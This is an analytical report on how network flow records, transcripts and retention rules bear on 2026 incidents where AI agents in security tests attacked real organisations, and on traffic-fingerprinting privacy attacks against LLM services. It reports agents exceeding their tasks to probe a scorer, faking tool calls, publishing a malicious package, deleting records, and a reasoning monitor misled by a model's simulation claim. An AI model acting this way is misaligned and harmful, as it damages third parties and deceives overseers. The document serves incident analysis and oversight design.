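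Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. The analysis took hours instead of days and let the company rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, published on 27 July 2026, includes examples of the commands. Flow records could have supplied times and destinations, but not the commands or the names of the credentials.

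Even with this log, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it or which model they used. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The connection emerged on 20 July, after OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. Three pieces of evidence then matched:

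- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own response.
- The storage account that the agents had used also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- So did the hostname of OpenAI's package server.

The credentials were inside stored files, so finding them required access to the files' content. The hostname could have been in enriched metadata, but neither company says which log it came from. Hugging Face might have contacted OpenAI several days earlier if it had been able to look up the hostname's owner when the hostname first appeared.

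### Whether reading the agents' reasoning would have helped

A model usually writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it acts. OpenAI had long monitored this text, but mainly where its own staff used coding agents, and less in research tests such as ExploitGym. It has since extended the monitoring, and says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

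OpenAI's statement is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI is judging a system it expanded after the incident, when it knew what to look for. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so it is not evidence for or against the statement.

Paging the security team also might not have stopped the run. Staff received the port-sweep alert much earlier and let the run continue. But an alert based on the agent's reasoning can include its plan, which leaves responders less to work out. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also adding detectors for data theft and unusual traffic volume, so it evidently doesn't intend to rely on reasoning alone.

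METR used message and transcript content to reach two conclusions that no network record could have supported. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They also found that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway.

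The transcripts had weaknesses too. They were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked tool calls, where the transcript listed a different command from the one the agent had run. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

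Flow records could help investigators detect faked tool calls in an agent's transcript. A device at the network exit makes these records independently of the transcript, so faking a tool call doesn't change them. If the transcript lists a command that only waits for a minute, but the flow records include a large upload during that minute, an investigator knows something is wrong. Flow records wouldn't expose a fake command that never used the network.

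The transcripts also lacked a time for each action. METR had to reconstruct the times and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Flow records could have supplied the times of many actions that opened connections.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which its model Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The tests ran in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

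The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything.

The three incidents would look quite different in flow records:

- **A mistaken target.** Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
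- **A malicious package.** Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.
- **A wide scan.** An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The scan is the easiest to detect. The scan detectors of 2004 would have raised an alarm after 20 addresses or fewer, given the limits they used.

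The other two incidents would look much more ordinary on a company's network. Developers upload packages to PyPI all the time, and the flow record is the same whether or not the package is malicious. PyPI's own security systems, which could read the package, removed this one. A few hundred database rows could fit in a download smaller than a photograph. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, Opus 4.7 also deleted records. A command to delete data may take only a few hundred bytes, so a flow record shows almost nothing about how much damage the command did.

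But Anthropic believed that the test machines in these runs had no internet access, so the right allowlist for them had no outside destinations. Any connection from a test machine to a public address should have raised an alarm. This is the best case for flow records among the 2026 incidents, because such a simple rule would probably have worked without examining any content.

It could also have worked early, because Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about the 30th action of its run and published the first malicious package at about the 1,400th. Each run in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, which would have given staff time to respond. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It doesn't describe the logs, so they may not have covered every connection.

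### The fourth incident, and a search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's first review missed a fourth incident because the AI agents it used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found those runs in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. The run was about seven months old by then, so network logs could have helped only if someone had kept them that long.

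Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

The first stage was in effect an attempt to work out from transcripts where the test machines had connected. This is inefficient, because a transcript can mention an address that the agent never contacted. A complete set of flow records from the machines would have shown their connections directly and left far fewer runs to read. Anthropic would still have needed the transcripts to judge what Claude did once it was online.

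Claude's reasoning was difficult to interpret. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had instead concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating them as simulated. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each result from the run in isolation, they judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly identified such signs in about 1% of its actions.

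The same bias can cause errors in automated monitoring. Anthropic tested several of its monitoring systems on the three original incidents. Its new live monitors detected the behaviour reliably, but one set of monitors that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. A flow record doesn't include the agent's explanation, so that explanation can't prevent a rule against outside connections from triggering an alarm.

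### Which events each kind of record could have revealed

The table assumes complete, unsampled flow records from the network where the agents ran or, for the commands at Hugging Face, from the victim's network. "Visible only in content" means flow records might include the connection but would not distinguish the act from legitimate use. Logs of individual API calls count as content.

| Event | Category | Stated or inferred |
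|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late May: message board and forbidden internet access | Visible but not acted on | Sighting stated, lack of an effective response inferred |
| OpenAI, 27 June: port sweep | Visible but not acted on | Alert and decision stated, visibility in flow records inferred |
| OpenAI, 4–5 July: heavy traffic to the package server | Visible in flow records | Inferred |
| OpenAI, from 8 July: messages between agents | Visible only in content | Inferred |
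| Hugging Face, 11–13 July: commands on production machines | Visible only in content | Inferred |
| OpenAI, 12 July: copying of a 731 MB private file | Visible only in content | Inferred |
| OpenAI, 19 July: unusual identity-related API calls | Visible only in content | Alert stated, absence from flow records inferred |
| Anthropic, all four incidents: internet access from test machines | Visible in flow records | Inferred |
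| Anthropic: scan of about 9,000 targets | Visible in flow records | Inferred |
| Anthropic: malicious code in the PyPI package | Visible only in content | Inferred |
| Anthropic: reading and deletion of a company's records | Visible only in content | Inferred |

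## What flow records reveal about the people agents work for

A company that keeps flow records instead of content gives up some oversight, as the incidents of 2026 showed, and expects better privacy for its users in return. But destinations, times and sizes can also reveal private information about those users. In 2016, researchers at Stanford University used telephone records to measure how much such records can reveal.

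### What the Stanford study inferred from call records

Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell wrote an Android app that copied volunteers' call and text logs. The logs contained phone numbers, times and lengths, but not what anyone said or wrote. *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata* (Akpan, 2016) reports that 823 adults supplied records of 251,788 calls and 1,234,231 texts. The app also collected information from the volunteers' Facebook accounts so the team could check some of its guesses.

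The team first had to find out whose numbers these were. Automated searches of Facebook, Yelp and Google Places identified 32% of 30,000 randomly chosen numbers. Adding 70 minutes of Google searches and a $19.95 public-records service raised the share to 82%.

The next step was to draw conclusions about the volunteers. The table combines results from Akpan, from Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016) and, for religion, from Mutchler (2014), in *MetaPhone the sensitivity of telephone metadata*, a preliminary report on 546 participants:

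| Inference | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Current city | middle of the largest cluster of businesses the person called | matched Facebook for 57% |
| Romantic partner | number of calls | 80% accuracy |
| Religion | religion of the organisations the person called most | right for 11 of 15 people |

In the preliminary report, 57% of participants had at least one call with a health service, 40% with a financial service and 10% with a legal one. Patterns of calls revealed more than single calls. One participant spoke at length with cardiologists, received calls from a pharmacy, and called a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Public sources confirmed that this participant had a heart condition. Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) notes that the team needed only about six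 months of records to make inferences like these.

Mutchler describes five such cases. The team confirmed two but didn't ask the other three people, because the matters were too sensitive. The study therefore shows that it is easy to make guesses about sensitive matters from call records, but not how often those guesses are right.

A flow record is a lot like a phone call record, with an IP address in place of the phone number. The main difference is that thousands of websites may share one IP address, whereas a business usually has its phone number to itself, so plain flow records reveal less than call records. Adding domain names makes them nearly as revealing.

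### A week of one agent's destinations

Imagine that the developer from the invoice example also asks the agent private questions, and that the employer keeps flow records with domain names. All the destinations here are invented:

| Day | Sites the agent contacts | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | a cardiology clinic, a maker of heart monitors | the developer may have a heart condition |
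| Tuesday | a hospital's billing page, a medical-debt charity | the bills are a problem |
| Wednesday | two debt-consolidation lenders, a credit-report service | so are other debts |
| Thursday | a bankruptcy court, an insolvency lawyer | the developer is considering bankruptcy |
| Friday | an employment lawyer, a trade union, a job board | there is a dispute with the employer |

No single row proves much, because the developer could be asking for a relative. Together, the rows suggest a story that most people would want to hide from their employer, who owns the records.

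Agents give an observer more evidence for this kind of profiling, but that evidence is less reliable. A person might look at three websites about a heart condition, while a research agent may visit dozens within minutes, which makes it easy to see which visits belong together. But the agent chooses many of the sites itself, so a visit to a bankruptcy court's website may reflect the agent's thoroughness more than its user's finances.

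Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, tested the idea with synthetic people, each described by 32 traits. They picked five traits for each person and had a model write three to five prompts for each of seven sessions, to simulate a week. An agent researched the prompts on the web, and another model tried to infer all 32 traits from the sites the agent had visited.

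On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average score across 35 test profiles was 0.98 for health insurance, 0.88 for employment status, and between 0.66 and 0.70 for political views, education and income. For some profiles, as many as 19 traits scored above 0.7. Most profiles had 6 to 10 such traits after three sessions and 12 to 14 after seven.

The highest scores are less impressive than they look. Most Americans have health insurance, so an observer could score well on insurance status by always guessing "insured". The prompts were also written around five of the traits, which made those traits easier to infer. The other traits usually scored lower, though often still above 0.5.

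Jeong and colleagues also tried to reconstruct individual prompts. For GPT Researcher, an open-source agent that visited about 70 domains per prompt in this test, the reconstructions scored 0.77 for matching the original prompt's purpose but only 0.52 for matching its subject. An observer would learn the kind of question more reliably than its details. Adding visit times did not consistently improve the reconstructions over using domain names alone.

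An observer with plain flow records would have to use IP addresses to identify the websites an agent visits. *Domain Name Encryption Is Not Enough* (2021) describes a way to do this, which works because a web page usually loads images, scripts and other files from several servers. The observer visits many websites in advance, notes the addresses each one uses, and looks for the same sequence in the target's records. This should work best against agents that operate a full browser, because an agent that downloads only the text of a page contacts fewer servers and leaves fewer addresses to match.

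### How traffic fingerprinting works

Destinations reveal little when an agent talks only to its model, since every question goes to the same place. Traffic fingerprinting tries to infer what an encrypted exchange contains from the sizes, directions and timing of its packets. It usually has five steps:

1. The observer chooses what to tell apart, such as questions about one sensitive topic and questions about anything else.
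2. They send many examples of each to the AI service and record the encrypted packets.
3. A program turns each recording into a list of numbers, including packet sizes, the gaps between packets, and the lengths of bursts (runs of packets in one direction).
4. A classifier learns which numbers go with which kind of question.
5. The observer records somebody else's traffic, cuts out one exchange and runs the classifier on it.

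TLS hides a message's text but not its length. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant. Models generate their answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. A packet containing "arrhythmia" is then eight bytes longer than one containing "no", even when both are encrypted.

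In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained a language model to propose sentences that fit a sequence of these token lengths. They used it to reconstruct parts of AI assistants' responses and infer the topics. Cloudflare responded by adding random padding to each token, but the problem persisted. McDonald and Bar Or later tested 28 models and estimated that 21 still sent about one token at a time. Li and colleagues note that a newer attack, NetEcho, aims to recover both prompts and responses from encrypted traffic.

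### Inferring the topic, the agent and the user's occupation

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, aimed for the topic of a conversation instead of its words. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. For comparison, they sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They scored their classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100% when a classifier finds every target without a false alarm. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. (The paper's text says 98%, but its results table doesn't support that.)

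They also projected that, for 17 models, an observer could find 5% to 20% of conversations about money laundering with no false alarms if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic.

That projection is fragile because, as in the misuse tests, low false-alarm rates are hard to verify. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true rate could be as high as 0.026% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, with 10,000 harmless conversations for each target, it would raise 13 false alarms for every target it found, so only about 7% of its alerts would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or advise a cautious reading, but they also point out that their attack improved with more training data and that an observer could watch the same person over many conversations.

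*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* describes AgentPrint, a system for identifying which agent a user is communicating with. It divides the traffic between the user and the agent into short time slices and counts the packets and bytes in each. AgentPrint distinguished 50 specialised agents with an F1 score of 0.866. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) The median score stayed above 0.80 when the traffic included agents that the classifier had never seen.

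The agents someone uses can reveal their occupation, because a doctor and a programmer use different ones. AgentPrint sorted 3,306 simulated users into 12 occupational groups, and the right group was among its top three guesses 73.9% of the time. Picking three groups at random would succeed 25% of the time. The simulated users came from occupations that make heavy use of language models, and accuracy fell to 58.9% when AgentPrint included all 923 occupations in its database. Accuracy was 69.1% for 49 real people, based on their preferences among agents.

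### The 2026 benchmark and its two sets of numbers

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, compared several of these attacks under the same conditions. They sent 60 prompts in six categories, such as summarising, coding and mathematics, to ten models, 100 times each. They also recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and clinical reasoning. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the model, the prompt category or the team's task from the encrypted packets alone.

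The abstract reports higher accuracy than the detailed experiments:

| Target | Chance | Abstract | Detailed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Prompt category | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| Task of an agent team | 10% | up to 90.7% | 85.3% to 86.0% |

The paper also gives two counts of the team recordings, 2,838 in the abstract and 3,970 in the methods. The larger count is better documented, and the paper doesn't explain the smaller one. The design allowed at most 4,500 runs, and the paper accounts for 4,112 of them: 3,970 left valid recordings, 100 succeeded but left no valid recording, and 42 failed. The detailed figures are safer to use, and they still show substantial leakage. Even with the traffic of only one agent in the team, the classifier correctly identified the task 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised.

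A real observer would probably do worse, for three reasons. The tests were closed-world, meaning every exchange belonged to a category the classifier had learned. Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own hardware, without a commercial provider's padding or the noise of the internet. They also assumed the observer knew where each exchange began and ended, which is hard to tell when an agent sends many requests over one connection or runs several sub-agents at once.

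Fingerprints can also go out of date. In a separate test, rewording the prompts cut accuracy in identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's answers are, cut accuracy to as little as 75%.

### How much leakage remains in a flow record

All of these fingerprinting attacks use the size and time of individual packets, or counts over short slices of time. A plain flow record keeps only the totals for a connection and its start and end times. Pouryousef and colleagues tested each family of features separately, which makes it possible to estimate how much information the totals contain:

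| Features available | Accuracy for the model | Accuracy for the prompt category | In a plain flow record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95.7% | 67.4% | no |
| Bursts | 94.2% | not reported | no |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% | 49.1% | no |
| Packet timing | 66.5% | 55.4% | no |
| Packet order | 48.0% | 36.6% | no |
| Rates | 47.8% | 42.2% | averages only |
| Total volume | 30.2% | 37.1% | yes |
| None (chance) | 10% | 16.7% | |

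For identifying the model, total volume preserves about 24% of the full classifier's advantage over guessing, and rates preserve 44%. For identifying the prompt category, using only the model's responses, total volume preserves 40% and rates preserve 50%. An analyst can calculate average rates from a flow record, so between a quarter and a half of the leakage may remain in flow records. There is no equivalent figure for the tasks of agent teams.

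This estimate could be too low, because the paper doesn't test volume and rates together. Outgoing traffic can also help. It revealed the prompt category 51.7% of the time, mostly because some kinds of prompt were much longer than others. But the estimate assumes one flow record per exchange. If a coding agent sends 40 requests over one connection, the record has a single pair of totals for all of them. The agent also resends the whole conversation with each request, which makes the length of any one prompt hard to recover.

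What remains is also fairly harmless. The main privacy problem with flow records is the destinations. Learning that somebody's agent contacted an insolvency lawyer is much more intrusive than learning that they probably asked for a summary rather than a calculation.

Setting a very short active timeout or capturing full packets, both common choices, can bring the fingerprinting risk back. AgentPrint needs packet and byte counts for short slices of time, and an exporter that closes its records every second would produce roughly that. A company that shortens the timeout to get faster alerts therefore makes its records more revealing. Full packet capture preserves everything these attacks use, even if the packets are encrypted, though a company may think encrypted packets are safe to store because nobody can read them.

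### What padding and batching cost

Providers can make fingerprinting harder by disguising the packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect:

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random filler in each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | extra data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | text arrives in larger, later pieces |
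| Fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | two to three times the traffic |

OpenAI and Microsoft added random filler after the researchers told them about the attack. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably removes the practical risk for now, though the score fell by less than five points. Batching worked much better on most of the other models they tested, but not on every service that already used it. Alibaba's service sent about 4.4 tokens at a time and was still among the most exposed.

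The 2026 benchmark suggests that hiding one type of feature won't be enough. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all the packet-size features, their classifier still identified the model 95.8% of the time, because bursts and timing carry much of the same information. They conclude that a good defence has to reshape the whole traffic pattern, which uses more bandwidth, slows traffic, or does both.

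These defences do little for someone whose employer keeps flow records. Batching leaves the amount of text unchanged, and random padding mostly averages out over a few hundred messages, so the total still reflects the length of the answer. Padding also doesn't hide the destination.

Hiding destinations requires changing what the agent does. Jeong and colleagues had an agent research decoy questions alongside the real one. With five decoys, the score for recovering the prompt's purpose fell from 0.77 to 0.57, but the agent had to research six questions to answer one. The decoys would also make it harder for the company to tell what normal traffic looks like.

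Visiting fewer sites seems a better idea. When Jeong and colleagues kept only a tenth of the domains, the score for the prompt's purpose fell to 0.61, but a model rated the resulting reports almost as highly as before (8.54 against 8.55). The agent would also cost less to run.

### Replacing addresses with pseudonyms

A company can also disguise the addresses in its flow records before analysts see them. *On the Utility of Anonymized Flow Traces for Anomaly Detection* (2008) compares the most popular methods. Applied to two agents at 10.0.1.5 and 10.0.1.9, they might give these results:

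| Method | 10.0.1.5 becomes | 10.0.1.9 becomes | What an analyst can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmarking | 0.0.0.0 | 0.0.0.0 | measure total traffic |
| Truncation | 10.0.1.0 | 10.0.1.0 | compare parts of the network |
| Random permutation | 87.14.201.9 | 140.3.66.27 | follow one agent over time |
| Prefix-preserving permutation | 52.7.130.97 | 52.7.130.107 | follow one agent, and see which agents are neighbours |

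Blackmarking and truncation protect users best, but they prevent analysts from counting suspicious flows per agent, and counting them was the most effective way to reduce false alarms. The two permutations allow such counts because each agent keeps the same pseudonym. The company can decide separately whether to disguise destinations. If it does, analysts can't compare them with a blocklist, unless the software makes the comparison before disguising them.

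A consistent pseudonym is weak because one match exposes everything recorded under it. If each of the company's 1,000 agents pushes to GitHub 22 times a day, once per run, and the pushes are spread evenly, there is one about every four seconds. A colleague who knows when one of the developer's commits reached GitHub would have only a few pseudonyms to choose from, and a second commit would usually identify the right one. The colleague could then read the rest of the developer's records for the week, including the visits to the insolvency lawyer.

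An observer may not need a known event, because people have recognisable habits. Jeong and colleagues cite earlier research in which as few as four visited domains singled out most users. *No NAT'd User left Behind* (2014) presents a method for recognising individuals who share an address, using only NetFlow records. The network in that study typically had more than 1,000 people online at once behind two addresses. If habits can identify someone among that many people, giving each agent a new address won't hide its user for long.

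If the pseudonyms changed every day, matching one to a person would expose only that day's records. But analysts would also be unable to notice an agent that leaks a little data each day, unless someone with the key could link records across days during an investigation. Pseudonyms help protect people from casual browsing by analysts, but a company shouldn't treat the records as anonymous.

### Using the same signal to catch misuse

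If packet patterns reveal what an agent is doing, they could help an overseer as well as a spy. Li and colleagues have shown this on a small scale in their misuse test. Several of the methods they tested were invented to identify the websites people visit over encrypted connections. Of these, Deep Fingerprinting did well, and Tik-Tok had the highest accuracy of any method, 98.1%, with four mistakes in 209 runs.

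This is evidence that fingerprinting can detect misuse, but it comes from only 20 staged misuse runs and depends on packet details that flow records omit.

Fingerprinting may be less useful against hijacked agents. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) examines attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. It argues that these attacks mainly change the content of tool calls rather than their structure, so detectors that use only metadata are ineffective. The metadata in that study describes tool calls, not packets, but detectors that use packet metadata could have the same problem. Li and colleagues likewise found that existing methods often miss malicious tasks whose workflows resemble those of harmless tasks.

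To use fingerprinting for oversight, a company would have to record the size and time of every packet for all its users. These records would also reveal a good deal about legitimate work. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best method identified which of five kinds of task an agent was doing with 72.7% accuracy.

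## How long to keep each kind of record, and what the law requires

A company that records its agents' activity must choose a retention period, which is how long it keeps each record before deleting it. A longer period helps investigators but exposes more private information to thieves, curious employees and courts.

To reconstruct an incident, a company must have kept its records for at least as long as the incident took to discover. If an agent has been leaking data for 60 days when somebody notices, and the company keeps records for 30 days, investigators will have records of only the second half of the leak. The deleted records probably contained the evidence of how it began.

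Discovering an incident doesn't protect the records unless somebody stops automatic deletion. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised package server when it took the server offline, so that copy no longer depended on any retention period. The agents' main message board began on 8 July. A strict 30-day limit would have deleted the first day's messages on 7 August, before METR's last visit to OpenAI on 15 and 16 August.

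### Three retention periods and the incidents of 2026

A hypothetical company keeps full packet captures for 72 hours, readable content for 30 days and flow records for 12 months. The table applies these periods to the incidents of 2026, including one that Google disclosed in September. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, during a test run by Irregular, the partner involved in Anthropic's incidents. Irregular said it had notified the AI companies in late July. The table gives the delay as a range where only the month is public.

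| Event | Discovery | Delay in days | 72-hour packets | 30-day content | 12-month flow records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach begins, 11 July | Hugging Face, 13 July | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| The same breach | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 8 | no | yes | yes |
| First file an agent wrote to OpenAI's package server, 20 April | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 90 | no | no | yes |
| Google's three break-ins, May | late July | 51–91 | no | no | yes |
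| Anthropic's earliest incident in its first review, April | 24 July | 85–114 | no | no | yes |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | August | 182–242 | no | no | yes |

Packet captures would have helped only Hugging Face, and most of the packets would have been encrypted. Thirty days of content would have covered the breach from both companies' sides, but not the months of activity before it.

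Flow records would have lasted long enough in every case, but they wouldn't have been enough to answer most of the important questions. Anthropic could describe what Claude did in the January incident only because it still had the transcript seven months later. Under a 30-day limit, it would have deleted the transcript long before anyone looked for it.

These transcripts came from tests that, according to Anthropic, ran on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data, so keeping them for a year would pose little risk to customers' privacy. Transcripts of customers' own work contain far more private information. A company could reasonably keep test transcripts much longer than customer transcripts, even if the same model produced both.

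### The US government's 72 hours and 30 months

The US government has used different retention periods for packets and other logs on its own networks. In 2021, after intruders used a tampered SolarWinds software update to get into federal agencies, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a logging memorandum, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (M-21-31). It gave agencies two years to meet all its requirements.

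Agencies had to keep full packet captures for 72 hours and event logs for at least 30 months, according to Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023). They had to keep the logs about 300 times as long as the captures. For the cloud logs it covers, AWS splits the 30 months into 12 months in instantly searchable storage and 18 months in slower storage.

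CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, told Nextgov that keeping packets for 72 hours allowed enough time to check whether an alert was real while limiting storage costs. Outside experts objected that agencies were unlikely to discover a breach that quickly and that encrypted packets had little value. Both points are sound, but they apply to different tasks. Seventy-two hours of packets could have helped the responders who investigated OpenAI's port-sweep alert on 27 June, but would have been useless for reconstructing an incident that nobody noticed for three months.

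CISA's guidance also narrowed the packet requirement by letting agencies leave out encrypted traffic and capture packets only at central points. Agencies did not have to decrypt traffic, but any that did had to keep the decrypted packets. An agency that followed this guidance would have captured few of the packets that carry web and API traffic.

The logs with the longer retention period contained more than flow records do. OMB's minimum fields included times, addresses and session identifiers, but also, where appropriate, the username and the command somebody ran. Commands can contain passwords, as they can in Elastic's logs, so M-21-31 isn't a precedent for keeping only metadata for 30 months.

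OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (M-26-14) rescinded M-21-31 on 22 May 2026. OMB said that keeping vast quantities of logs with no clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

| | M-21-31 (2021) | M-26-14 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs | 30 months | 12 months, searchable for the first 6 |
| Full packet capture | 72 hours | no period given |

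The 72-hour figure may still apply under the National Archives' *Transmittal No. 33 General Records Schedule 3.2*, which directs agencies to destroy packet captures after 72 hours unless they have a business reason to keep them longer. The schedule cites M-21-31 as its legal basis, but M-26-14 leaves records schedules in force.

M-26-14 is also inconsistent about how long logs must stay searchable. Its baseline requires six months, but the maturity level that agencies must reach within 320 days of CISA's detailed guidance requires only three. CISA published that guidance in August 2026 and encourages critical infrastructure operators to use it too, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*.

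A private company could adopt the 12-month period as a benchmark, since it would have covered every incident in the table above. But flow records alone would not meet the federal standard. They show the addresses, ports and protocols that OMB requires, but OMB also requires logs that identify which data somebody accessed, changed or destroyed.

### European law on personal data

Two principles in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limit the records a company may keep about people when it monitors AI agents. Data minimisation means collecting only the personal data necessary for a purpose, and storage limitation means keeping it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't specify a number of days, so a company has to justify its own retention period.

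The law applies if a record relates to an identifiable person. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a German website that logged visitors' dynamic IP addresses. The website could not identify the visitors without information from their internet provider. The court decided that the addresses were personal data for the website if it had a legal way to get that information and was reasonably likely to use it.

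The question is usually simpler for an employer, because it assigns the addresses itself. If 10.0.1.5 belongs to one developer's agent, the flow record of the GitHub push is personal data about that developer. A scheduled agent that no particular person controls may produce records that aren't personal data, unless its task or destinations relate to a particular person.

A company that replaces the addresses in its flow records with pseudonyms but keeps the key still holds personal data. The records may not be personal data for a recipient who doesn't have the key. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU banking authority had sent the consultancy Deloitte comments from shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of their names. The Court of Justice held that such data isn't automatically personal for a recipient who can't reasonably identify the people. A security contractor that receives pseudonymised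 flow records might benefit from this ruling, but not if the domain names show enough of a developer's habits to identify the developer.

National regulators have suggested more concrete periods. In 2021, France's data protection authority recommended keeping security logs of users' activity for six months to a year in most cases. Italy's authority has been stricter about employee data. In 2025 it fined the region of Lombardy €50,000 over practices that included keeping logs of staff's web browsing for 12 months and email metadata for 90 days. If a company has developers in Italy, keeping 12 months of named destinations may be unlawful even though the records contain no content.

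In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered an employer that had read an engineer's private messages on a work account. It told national courts to distinguish between monitoring the flow of communications and monitoring their content, and to require a stronger justification for monitoring content. It also asked whether the employer had warned its staff and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. An employer that can catch forbidden uploads with flow records will therefore find it harder to justify reading every prompt for that purpose.

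### What the Court of Justice decided about bulk retention

Governments have also tried to make telecommunications companies keep metadata about all their customers, in case the police need it later. The Court of Justice's rulings on these laws are useful here because the judges had to decide how intrusive records without content are, though the rulings don't directly cover an employer that monitors its own agents.

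| Case | Law in question | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | EU directive requiring 6 to 24 months of phone and internet metadata | invalid |
| *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) | Swedish and British retention laws | no general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, but targeted retention can be lawful for serious crime |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | French and Belgian laws | temporary general retention is possible during a serious threat to national security, and general retention of source addresses to fight serious crime |
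| *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) | French use of IP addresses against online piracy | general retention of source addresses is possible for ordinary crime, if providers keep them strictly apart from other data |

In 2014, the court accepted that leaving out content made the directive less severe, but struck it down anyway. Metadata taken as a whole could still reveal people's habits, movements and relationships. In *Tele2 Sverige*, the court went further and found that a profile built from metadata could be as sensitive as the content itself. The invented week in the previous section, with its cardiology clinic and insolvency lawyer, shows why.

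The later rulings are more lenient about source addresses, which show who was using a connection but not whom they contacted. A flow record contains both ends of the connection, so it is closer to the data the court protected more strictly. By the same reasoning, a company could keep its list of which agent had which address for a year, and delete or coarsen the destinations sooner. It could then no longer search its older records for a destination it later learned was malicious.

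The European Commission began work on a new data retention law in 2025, with a public consultation and an impact assessment. That December, Germany's justice ministry proposed that internet providers keep source IP addresses for three months. Both concern service providers' records about their customers, not a company's records of its own AI agents.

### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period only for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or judges whether people can repay a loan. An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside this category.

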